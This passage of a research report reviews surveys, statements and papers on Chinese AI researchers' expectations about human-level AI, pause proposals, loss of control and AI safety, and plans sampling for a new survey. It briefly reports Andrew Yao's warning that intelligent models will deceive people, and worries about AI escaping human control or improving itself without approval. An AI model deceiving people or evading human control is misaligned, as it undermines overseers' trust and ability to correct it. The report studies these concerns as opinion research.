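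The definitions also differ in ways that could have made the 2021 dates later. HLMI only has to do tasks better and more cheaply than people, but some respondents took strong AI to mean a machine with a mind. One reason they gave for why it couldn't be achieved was that machines cannot produce consciousness or emotions, although the definition required neither. Someone with this view could expect HLMI in 2040 and still think strong AI will never be achieved. Strong AI also includes superintelligence, so some respondents may have given the later date at which they expected that.

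Zeng and Sun also asked when people expected strong AI to be developed, whereas the 2016 respondents were told to consider only what was feasible. Some of the Chinese respondents who said strong AI couldn't be achieved argued that the risks and ethical problems should restrict its development. Such a view is about what people ought to allow, so it should not have affected the dates given in the 2016 survey.

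The answer format matters at least as much. In 2016 each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, while in 2021 each picked one date from a list. We can't tell whether a person who picked 2050 considered strong AI 50% likely by then or 90% likely. If many people picked a date by which they were fairly sure strong AI would exist, their answers would look later than a 50% forecast even if both groups had the same beliefs.

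Some answers on the list may also not have been serious forecasts. Although 88% of respondents in AI chose a date, a smaller share, "over 76%", seems to have said strong AI was achievable. Some respondents apparently gave a date for something they hadn't called possible, unless they skipped one of the questions.

The five years between the surveys are the least likely explanation. Forecasts in the ESPAI became earlier between 2016 and 2023, so if time explained the difference, forecasts in China would have had to become later.

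The 2016 result is better evidence than the 2021 survey on whether Chinese researchers expect human-level AI sooner or later than others do, even though it covers only 36 people. Chinese and American respondents answered the same questions in the same weeks, so wording and timing can't explain the gap between them. The 2021 survey had no foreign respondents, so its results can only be compared with those of a survey that used a different definition and format. Even so, researchers who work in China may expect human-level AI later than their former classmates abroad.

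### Support for a pause in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within days, Zeng, Sun and two colleagues began surveying people in China about the proposal. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) covers the 566 people who had answered an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. They came from most of China's provinces and from many fields, and 92% already knew about large AI models. The Center doesn't explain how it recruited them, so the margins of error are unknown, as they were in 2021.

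| Answer | Share of 566 respondents |
|---|---|
| Support a pause for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27% |
| Support a six-month pause for all large models | 6% |
| Do not support a pause | 31% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 30% |

Some respondents who doubted that a pause would work may have wanted one if every laboratory could be made to comply, while others may have thought the whole exercise pointless. One respondent called the letter "just a show". A third of respondents favored a pause, and either a third or nearly two thirds opposed it, depending on whether the doubters are counted as opponents.

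A little over 27% of AI researchers supported one of the two kinds of pause, compared with 33% of all respondents. Among people who work on large models, 46% were opposed, more than in any other field. These percentages would fit a group of 70 people, 32 of them opposed, or a multiple of that. People who build such systems would have had the most to lose from a pause, so it is perhaps more surprising that over a quarter wanted one.

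Most respondents who opposed a pause still supported mandatory safety rules. The Center also asked whether a framework for ethics, safety and governance should be compulsory for all large models that serve society, and 91% said yes. Support was 83% among respondents who opposed the pause, 81% among people who work on large models, and 93% among other AI and machine learning researchers. At least 27% of those who work on large models must therefore have both opposed the pause and supported a mandatory framework.

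However, the 91% figure is weak evidence of concern because the question combined ethics, safety and governance, included no trade-off, and didn't specify what the framework would require. A person could agree because they feared losing control of AI or because they wanted chatbots to be polite. The pause question was better in that supporting a pause meant giving something up.

Most respondents expected large models to be good for them (84%) and for society (86%). Those who supported a pause cited concerns including models nobody could explain, misuse, unemployment and the destruction of humanity. Opponents argued that the benefits were greater, that development and governance could go together, or that nobody could really stop the research. Some thought worries about the technology were meaningless because it was overrated.

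### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University in 2024

Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students between 18 and 20 April 2024, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of the country's AI researchers are recruited from them. But the survey was open to students of every subject, so it doesn't directly measure AI researchers' views.

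Corvino and Li recruited through "Treehole", an online platform that each university restricts to its current students. They paid between 3 and 20 yuan (0.42 to 2.80 US dollars) through WeChat, and excluded people whose stated university or internet address didn't match. These measures kept out strangers and repeat answers, but couldn't make the sample representative, since students chose whether to take part. The organizers were reassured that the sample was 60% men and 40% women, which matched their estimate for the two universities, but it could still have had too many AI enthusiasts.

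| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| AI could pose a threat to the human race | 17% | 64% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |

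The 17% is far below the 68% who told Zeng and Sun three years earlier that strong AI poses an existential risk, but the two figures can't show a trend because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. The 2021 respondents judged strong AI, so they could assume a machine at least as capable as a person. The students judged "machines with AI", and only half of them thought that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. Corvino and Li also asked "How worried are you", and a student could accept that the danger exists without being worried about it. They report the answers as agreement and disagreement, with 19% neutral or uncertain.

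The same students looked more concerned when they ranked the risks of AI. Existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy, and came third when Corvino and Li combined the full rankings. But when the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The two rankings are compatible, because a respondent can think that AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still think that extinction is among the worst things AI could cause.

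The answers on cooperation are also easy to misread. Corvino and Li interpret the 61% who disagreed as believing that safe AI requires the United States and China to cooperate, but students who thought AI wouldn't be safe with or without cooperation should have disagreed too.

The students' support for a pause is close to the 33% in the 2023 survey, but their opposition is 13 points higher. The students had no option to say that a pause wouldn't work, so those who held that view may have chosen "disagree". Support was higher in the United States, at 51% to 61% in two polls of adults in 2023. However, those polls covered the general public a year earlier, and in at least one of them respondents were told that technology leaders had signed the open letter. A fair comparison would require asking students at leading American universities the same question.

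Students at Tsinghua were less likely than those at Peking University to believe that AI would surpass human intelligence. Tsinghua is more oriented toward science, and its respondents reported more familiarity with AI. Similarly, scientists in the 2021 survey were more likely to answer "never", and Walsh's experts expected human-level AI later than the public did. Surveys of the Chinese public or of students in general may therefore exaggerate how soon AI researchers in China expect human-level AI.

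Corvino and Li warn that students may have given socially desirable answers about regulation and relations with the United States, since they had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. The 85% support for regulation therefore shows at most that few students were willing to oppose it.

### Public opinion and the search for other surveys

Polls of the general public are more common, and they mostly find enthusiasm. The magazine Asterisk cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which over 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. According to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026), a University College London survey found attitudes in China "strikingly positive". Asterisk argues that such questions can't separate people who are excited about AI from people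 who think they have no choice but to keep up with it. The same doubt applies to the finding that 80% of students expected more good than harm.

None of this is evidence about AI researchers. A limited search in Chinese and English for surveys of AI researchers or practitioners in China from 2022 to 2026 found only the 2023 survey on the pause. Others may exist, particularly inside companies or professional associations that don't publish their results.

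The China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientific societies, would be a natural organizer of a survey of Chinese AI researchers. The only relevant study the search found from its network is *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* ("An analysis of Chinese citizens' awareness of and attitudes toward AI"; Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses the fourteenth national survey of citizens' scientific literacy, which samples the general population, so even a very large sample would include few AI researchers.

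## What Chinese researchers say in interviews, statements and papers

Chinese AI researchers have said much more about general AI and its dangers in speeches, interviews and papers than in surveys. These sources include the researchers' reasons, which surveys mostly leave out. But the sources can't show how common a view is, because journalists, conference organizers and foreign analysts seek out speakers who are prominent or have something striking to say.

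Speakers also have to consider what they can safely say. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, explains that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message because they've been told to. They have a good deal of freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. The author doubts that warnings about AI are mainly a show for foreigners, since most of the speakers addressed Chinese audiences in Chinese.

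### Doubts about large language models

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn from vast amounts of text. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected statements by senior Chinese scientists on whether such models can lead to general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds most human cognitive skills. It found a high degree of skepticism that language models could do so by themselves.

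Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the most categorical. He says that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI, and he compares their achievements to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He also thinks the models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, lack a cognitive architecture, and reason poorly about causes and mathematics. Language models have since become much better at mathematics, so he might drop that objection today, but his objection about architecture doesn't depend on test scores.

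Other scientists name different gaps:

| Researcher | Position | What they think is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua professor, founder of the model developer Zhipu | A body in the world; ideas from the workings of the brain |
| Zhang Yaqin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Efficient computation; an understanding of the physical world |
| Huang Tiejun | Founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Information from several senses, processed in real time |
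| Xu Bo and Pu Muming | Directors of institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Interaction with the environment; learning rules closer to the brain's |
| Zheng Qinghua | President of Tongji University | Modest needs for data and computing; stable memory; logical reasoning |
| Li Wu | Director of a neuroscience laboratory at Beijing Normal University | Resemblance to the way the human brain works |

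Tang and Huang both expect the scaling laws to hold, so they think models will keep improving as developers add data, computing power and parameters. They doubt only that this will be enough to reach general AI. Tang and Zhu would both count as skeptics on a survey question about whether language models "can lead to general AI", but they would probably give quite different forecasts for the next generation of models.

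The scientists' views also fit their jobs fairly well. Tang founded a company that sells language models, and he thinks they can still improve a lot. Zhu set up his institute on the premise that they are a dead end. Zeng Yi, who ran the 2021 survey, says that only AI that mirrors the human brain will be truly beneficial, and he is building a system of artificial neurons that communicate in timed pulses, as nerve cells do. They may have chosen work that suited their beliefs, or they may be defending work they had already chosen.

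Government funding could have a similar effect. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI alongside large models. Wu Zhaohui, vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for several approaches in March 2024, and in April a Beijing district published a three-year plan for AI with a physical body. An institute director competing for this money has a reason to say that language models aren't enough, whether or not that is true.

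Hannas and colleagues also looked for signs of these doubts in research papers. They searched in Chinese and English for work since 2021 on both general AI and large language models, found 78 papers, and discarded 15 as off topic. They picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of research on problems that keep language models from becoming general. These papers aren't necessarily evidence of doubt, because someone convinced that language models will become general AI would also have good reason to do the same research. One paper surveys how models learn a task from examples in a prompt, and another concerns more efficient ways to adapt large models to new uses.

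It is also unclear whether researchers in China are more skeptical than those elsewhere. Hannas and colleagues say the Chinese criticisms resemble those of international experts, who face the same technical problems. They conclude only that "an influential part" of China's AI community has these doubts.

### When general AI might arrive

Someone who rejects language models can still expect general AI fairly soon by another route. Huang argued in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevents a machine from matching or surpassing the human brain. According to Logogram, he has predicted ever since that general AI will arrive around 2045. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, and do it orders of magnitude faster.

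That date is very close to the 2044 forecast of the China-educated respondents in the 2016 expert survey and the 2047 forecast of all respondents in the 2023 round. But Huang didn't attach a probability to his date, and he was describing machines much faster than people, which HLMI doesn't require. More notably, he gave about the same year in 2015 and 2024, while the overall ESPAI forecast moved much earlier. His forecast may depend more on a long-held argument about copying the brain than on recent progress in language models.

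The views of company researchers are harder to determine. In *ChinAI #343*, Ding points readers to an open discussion among the heads of AI teams at Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu about technical trends and where China stands relative to the United States. Such discussions show which arguments are current, but they are a less reliable guide to what the speakers privately expect, since investors, recruits and officials may be listening.

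An outside analyst's summary suggests that people at these companies expect slower progress than their American counterparts do. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, or using AI systems to build better ones, but believe it won't take off for a long time because they have limited computing power and are progressing more slowly.

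This reasoning combines a forecast for China with one for the United States. A chip shortage in China is a good reason to expect such a takeoff later there, but it is much weaker evidence about when one might happen in the United States. A Chinese engineer might think that an American company will build HLMI by 2035 and that no Chinese company will do so before 2045. The ESPAI questions are about when HLMI will first exist anywhere, but respondents who work around a chip shortage every day may well answer for their own country.

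Many observers also think that Chinese firms care more about applications than about general AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to constraints on the industry and to government policy. The government's "AI+" initiative aims for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

A company's priorities are weak evidence of what its researchers believe. An engineer who is sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within ten years may still spend the day improving a shopping assistant because the employer needs revenue this year. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that experts long insisted China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced of AGI's importance. A survey could check whether this is true of researchers by asking them separately what they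 expect and what their employer rewards.

### One professor's account of disbelief in an intelligence explosion

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) include direct testimony about opinion in China on an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

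Participant 12, "a professor from China", told Field and colleagues how people respond to posts about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network: "people don't think it's possible... they think it's years ahead". The professor added that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and mostly want to make money. Field and colleagues say that participants familiar with Chinese research communities reported widespread skepticism, but they quote only this professor on it and call their international comparisons speculative.

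This is one person's account of what other people think, and Weibo users aren't a sample of AI researchers. The quotation also combines two beliefs. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible has little reason to prepare for one, while someone who thinks it is years away might want to start now.

The professor seems to take the idea seriously. Elsewhere in the interviews, Participant 12 predicts that companies will try to remove humans from AI research once humans become the bottleneck, and tells researchers, "You become irrelevant." So the professor, who has a Chinese background, reports widespread disbelief but doesn't seem to share it. Field and colleagues don't say where the professor works now, so this could be the view of a researcher in China or a Chinese researcher abroad.

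Two other results from the study suggest that this skepticism may not be specific to China. Academics were generally more skeptical than employees of leading AI companies, a category that Field and colleagues limited to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Chinese academics may doubt an intelligence explosion because they are academics. Participants with European perspectives, particularly from Germany and Britain, also described skepticism at odds with the mood in Silicon Valley.

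The ESPAI figures fit this reading, since only 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct. If few researchers in China accept the argument, their views resemble those of machine learning researchers elsewhere. To isolate a national difference, a survey would have to compare Chinese academics with foreign academics, and researchers at Chinese companies with researchers at foreign companies.

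### Warnings about losing control

Zeng Yi has given some of the starkest warnings, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes several of them. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in the short and long term. In March 2024 he suggested that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

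Zeng is also among the scientists who want to model AI on the brain instead of relying on language models. People who doubt today's methods can evidently still fear what later ones could produce, so it would be a mistake for a survey to treat skepticism about language models as a sign of low concern.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, and its memo collects only encouraging statements. These come from few people. Zeng appears in four of the five entries about individual Chinese experts. The memo also includes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. MIRI says that the policy scholar Xue Lan has similar fears, but quotes him only on fragmented international agreements.

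Huang Tiejun, who has written about AI risk for longer than most, published a paper with six co-authors in 2021 on security risks from general AI. They traced these risks to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable machine consciousness. They proposed understanding the systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardizing how people build them. Logogram's author finds the paper confused in places. For example, Huang and his co-authors call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instill human values in AI, but write in the next paragraph that reproducing those values this way would be extremely difficult. The paper is still good evidence of early concern because it came out before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular topic.

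Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took up safety more recently. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which would be a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Zhou says safety has fallen behind. The slogan doesn't specify how to respond, so people who accept it might disagree about whether developers should spend more on safety or slow down work on capabilities.

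Huang has likewise called for as much investment in managing risks as in development. According to Logogram, however, Huang's academy has not been a major producer of safety research, while Zhou's laboratory supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, also spoke of losing control in 2022, but he meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain. He said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. The dangers he stressed were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

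Zeng and Zhang would presumably both agree that humans could "lose control" of AI, but Zeng is thinking of a future system that might wipe people out, and Zhang of a present one that misbehaves in ways nobody can explain. Zhang is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells security technology for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the risks of present systems. Survey designers who ask about loss of control should specify which kind they mean.

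### Accepting the danger but ranking it low

Few of the available statements say that AI could never escape human control. More often, people acknowledge the danger but rank other things above it. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges that humans could lose control of general AI. The think tank gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers loss of control unlikely in the near term.

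A ranking like this depends on the planning horizon as well as the size of the risk. Suppose two researchers both give a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI this century, and expect almost none of that risk to fall in the next five years. If one sets priorities for a five-year plan and the other for the century, the first ranks the risk much lower, even though they agree on the probabilities. The ESPAI question on whether society should prioritize safety research more has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify a period.

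Chan writes that policymakers in China are currently more worried about other dangers, namely the political and social effects of AI, such as deepfakes of leaders, harm to children and emotional dependence on chatbots. Lee describes a smaller community that is concerned with catastrophic risk and appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. She also notes that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. When a Chinese researcher says in public that AI *anquan* is important, it is often unclear which of these dangers they mean.

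The timing of a warning also affects its value as evidence. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI, so researchers who have said the same since then are agreeing with the leadership. Huang's 2021 paper is therefore better evidence of personal conviction than a similar warning from August 2026 would be. Researchers who call for slowing down AI, however, are disagreeing with the government, because the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" after American executives proposed it in September 2026.

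### What signatures can show

Huang and Zeng signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. MIRI notes that Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A signature shows that a person was willing to endorse a particular text in public, and opinions can change afterward. According to Logogram, Huang said in mid-2025 that the right response to the risks was to speed up defenses rather than slow the development of capabilities. He gave no sign of regretting his signature. If a survey now asked him whether he supports a pause, he could plausibly say yes or no.

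A missing signature is even weaker evidence of a researcher's views. The researcher may never have seen the letter, may have disliked one clause, or may have worried about signing a foreign organization's text. In the 2023 survey on the pause, more than a quarter of AI researchers supported pausing, and counting signatures would have missed nearly all of them.

Joint statements from international meetings have a different limitation, because participants negotiate wording that everyone present can accept. Field and colleagues cite a statement adopted in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Scientists who agree to this presumably think AI might one day improve itself, so at least some participants don't share the disbelief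 that Participant 12 describes. But the organizers choose whom to invite, and people who find the subject silly probably don't attend.

In November 2023, the Chinese government joined other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for safe and human-centered AI. Its signature shows China's diplomatic position but not how many Chinese researchers agree with the declaration.

### Safety organizations and company practice

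In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the launch critical evidence about the Chinese debate. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* suggests the association could become important, given how little else China has done about catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

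The association adds only limited evidence of what researchers think. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes it as a network of people who already work at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions, with no staff or budget of its own. Its leaders include Zeng, Yao and Xue, whose views were already public. Their letters, their speeches and the offices they hold are best counted as evidence about three people, no matter how many documents they appear in.

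An official working group on AI safety standards has more influence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou chairs it and that at its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for anticipating the risks of the most advanced systems. Its four vice-chairs come from a telecommunications research academy and from bodies responsible for computer security and policing. The group's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents, but also data security and the protection of personal information, so a researcher could join without fearing superintelligence.

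Company practice provides another indirect measure. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of those specific models, and only nine of the 31 had results available by the time of release.

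These figures are weak evidence of how much the people who built the models care about safety. Companies may test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does, and the review gave no comparable figure for American companies. Lee suggests that Chinese developers usually worry most about breaking content rules, which could put the business at risk. Engineers at such a company might care a lot about catastrophic risk but have no say in what it publishes.

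### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI counts Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI for its report *State of AI Safety in China*. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI's report identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

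That is an increase of 58% in ten months. If papers appeared at random at a constant average rate, two months picked in advance would differ by this much only about 3% of the time, so the growth is probably real. But monthly output rises and falls with conference deadlines, so comparing two months gives only weak evidence of a trend.

Even real growth needn't mean that researchers have become more concerned. The number of safety papers in a month can be written as

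N = R × k × s

where R is the number of AI researchers in China, k is the number of papers each of them writes on average, and s is the share of those papers that deal with safety. If R and k together grew by 58%, N would grow by 58% with no change in s. To measure a shift toward safety, one would need the total number of Chinese AI papers in the same months.

The share s is also a poor measure of belief, because it depends on which papers count. For its 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers relevant to the safety of advanced AI with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Many dealt with robustness, such as how well models resist users who try to get around their restrictions. Someone might do this research because they fear catastrophe, because a regulator requires it, or because a conference is likely to accept it.

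Chinese paper counts could instead understate concern compared with Western ones, because AI safety work in China has little funding. Nick Corvino, who wrote the ChinaTalk essay and ran the 2024 student survey, met many people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time but saw no career in it. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of jobs, not a lack of interest. He estimates that Western donors give 250 to 600 million US dollars a year to AI safety, while independent groups in China have "basically no money".

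### Questions to add to a survey

The existing ESPAI questions already cover an intelligence explosion and the priority of safety research. The public debate in China suggests several additions:

| Draft question | Why it would help |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that the first HLMI will be mainly a scaled-up language model? | Separates doubt about the method from doubt about the date |
| Which approach to AI do you mainly work on? | Shows whether people favor the approach they work on |
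| When will HLMI first exist anywhere in the world? When will an organization in China first build it? | Separates technical expectations from the effects of scarce chips |
| How much does your employer reward progress toward general AI, compared with useful applications? | Separates researchers' beliefs from company priorities |
| How likely is it that an AI system will escape human control and cause a catastrophe within 10 years? Within 50 years? | Defines loss of control and specifies the period |
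| Should developers slow down work on capabilities? Should they spend more on safety? | Lets people support one without the other |
| If pay and career prospects were equal, how much of your time would you spend on safety research? | Separates interest from funding |
| What percentage of AI researchers in China think an intelligence explosion is possible? | Tests claims about what colleagues believe |

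Organizers should ask the last question together with one about the respondent's own view. Suppose 40% of researchers in China think an intelligence explosion is possible, but their average guess is that 10% do. Participant 12 could then be describing the public mood accurately even though many colleagues privately disagree with it. If the average guess were close to the true figure, outsiders could put more trust in what Chinese researchers say about one another.

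## Deciding whom to survey and how many

The organizers of a new survey have to choose a population first, because it determines what they can claim. They need to survey people who do AI research in China now, wherever those people studied, to describe what AI researchers in China think. If they want to know whether people educated in China hold different opinions, they need graduates of Chinese universities, including those abroad. A claim about the people who build AI in China also requires surveying engineers who never publish.

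If the organizers can afford to survey only one group, it should be researchers working in China. Nobody has surveyed a random sample of them, while the ESPAI records probably already include hundreds of graduates of Chinese universities. With more money, the organizers could add Chinese-educated researchers abroad and researchers abroad who were educated elsewhere, asking all three groups the same questions in the same weeks. Comparing the two Chinese-educated groups would help show whether views vary with where people work, and comparing the two groups abroad would help show whether they vary with background.

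### Where Chinese-educated researchers work

The best data on migration come from studies of NeurIPS authors. The think tank MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, traced these authors' careers for *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and an earlier edition. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continues the series with about 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The table's 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the rest come from Carnegie.

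| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The last row affects how we read the older surveys. If the 2019 proportion also held in 2016, about 13 of the 36 Chinese-educated respondents to the 2016 expert survey worked in China. In a similar group drawn in 2025, about 25 would. The average opinion of "researchers educated in China" could therefore change between rounds even if nobody changed their mind, because more of them now work in China.

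Few of these people seem to have returned from abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 Chinese-educated researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere. The growth in China seems to come mostly from younger people who never left. Differences between Chinese-educated researchers at home and abroad may therefore partly reflect age, unless the organizers allow for career stage.

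Carnegie's percentages may be a little high. *The Economist* analyzed a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors (La Nación, *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*). It found that 51% had Chinese first degrees. It estimated that about 37% were based in China (City AM, *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*). Carnegie's sample was larger but included only authors with structured online profiles, which over-represents academia and under-represents industry (Hindustan Times, *The two-horse AI talent race*).

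On either estimate, NeurIPS 2025 had roughly 9,500 to 10,500 authors working in China and another 4,000 to 4,600 Chinese-educated authors working elsewhere. Only about 3% of Carnegie's authors in China studied abroad, which suggests perhaps 300 such people at the whole conference. At the 2016 response rate, inviting all of them would produce about 65 responses, too few to separate the effect of where people studied from the effect of where they work with any precision.

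### Authors at international conferences

The easiest sampling frame to build is a list of authors with a Chinese affiliation who recently published at the venues the ESPAI uses. Grace and colleagues drew their 2023 sample from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Using the same six would make the answers comparable with those from the rest of the series. The list can be complete, since the reviewing platform OpenReview makes accepted papers public. In *From Beijing to San Francisco* (2025), Praas, Spanz and colleagues used OpenReview to analyze the institutions behind every paper at NeurIPS 2025.

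At ICLR 2026, institutions in mainland China accounted for 43.7% of accepted papers, compared with 31.9% for the United States, according to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*. Hong Kong added another 7.7%. The organizers should decide in advance whether "China" includes Hong Kong, and report Hong Kong's results separately either way, because its universities recruit differently and work largely in English.

But conference authors are a small and selected part of the field. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) cites an estimate by the data company Digital Science that China has 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States has 14,000. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports a similar figure for China from another study, 52,000 in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. If these counts define AI researchers much as the conferences do, NeurIPS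 2025 authors in China make up about a fifth of the country's AI researchers.

The rest include engineers who don't publish, people whose papers were rejected, and many applied researchers. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese authors submitted more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI in 2026 and had 541 accepted, about 13%. The conference accepted 164 papers on machine learning and only 11 on robotics. People who work with robots might well have different expectations about when machines will do physical jobs, so authors from robotics conferences would be worth adding as a separate group.

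Attendance lists cannot replace author lists. At IJCAI in Bremen, 669 people from China registered, but 雷峰网's reporter saw far fewer at the venue. The program's vice-chair attributed much of the shortfall to visa refusals.

The choice of conference year matters too. In March 2026, NeurIPS published rules that appeared to bar institutions on a broad US sanctions list, including several Chinese companies. It reversed them within four days and apologized for the error. But the China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). One former area chair said that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

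A list of NeurIPS 2026 authors may therefore lack the Chinese researchers who are most cautious about politics, which would be a serious fault in a survey on a politically sensitive subject. The effect could also be small, since Chinese researchers still submitted over 60% of IJCAI's papers after the China Computer Federation (CCF) downgraded it from its A list to its B list. But a downgrade is a milder signal than a call for a boycott. Until someone compares China's share of NeurIPS authors in 2025 and 2026, it would be safer to use NeurIPS 2025 together with ICLR 2026.

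### Chinese-language journals and conferences

A list of authors in Chinese-language journals and at CCF conferences would include people who rarely or never publish in English. Many of them probably work at less famous universities or on applications. The list would miss researchers who publish only in English, including much of the elite at Tsinghua and Peking University.

CSET, the Georgetown center that studied Chinese views of language models, has experience with such lists. For a study of work related to general AI, its analysts searched Chinese and international journal databases for papers from 2018 to 2022. They kept 850 papers, which had more than 2,000 authors in total, and left out thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars, drones, urban surveillance and teaching.

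Survey organizers would have to decide whether everyone who wrote those thousands of papers counts as an AI researcher. Someone who uses a standard image-recognition program to inspect crops may know little about the frontier of the field. Including many such people would make the Chinese sample more applied than the ESPAI's, and any resulting difference in answers could be mistaken for a national one. A workable rule is to include authors whose paper proposes or evaluates an AI method, and to keep their results separate from those of the international conference authors.

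### Members of Chinese AI societies

The CCF, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Association of Automation could reach people whose addresses outsiders don't have. A society could also draw a random sample from its membership database, which would be much better than the open link that Zeng and Sun used in 2021.

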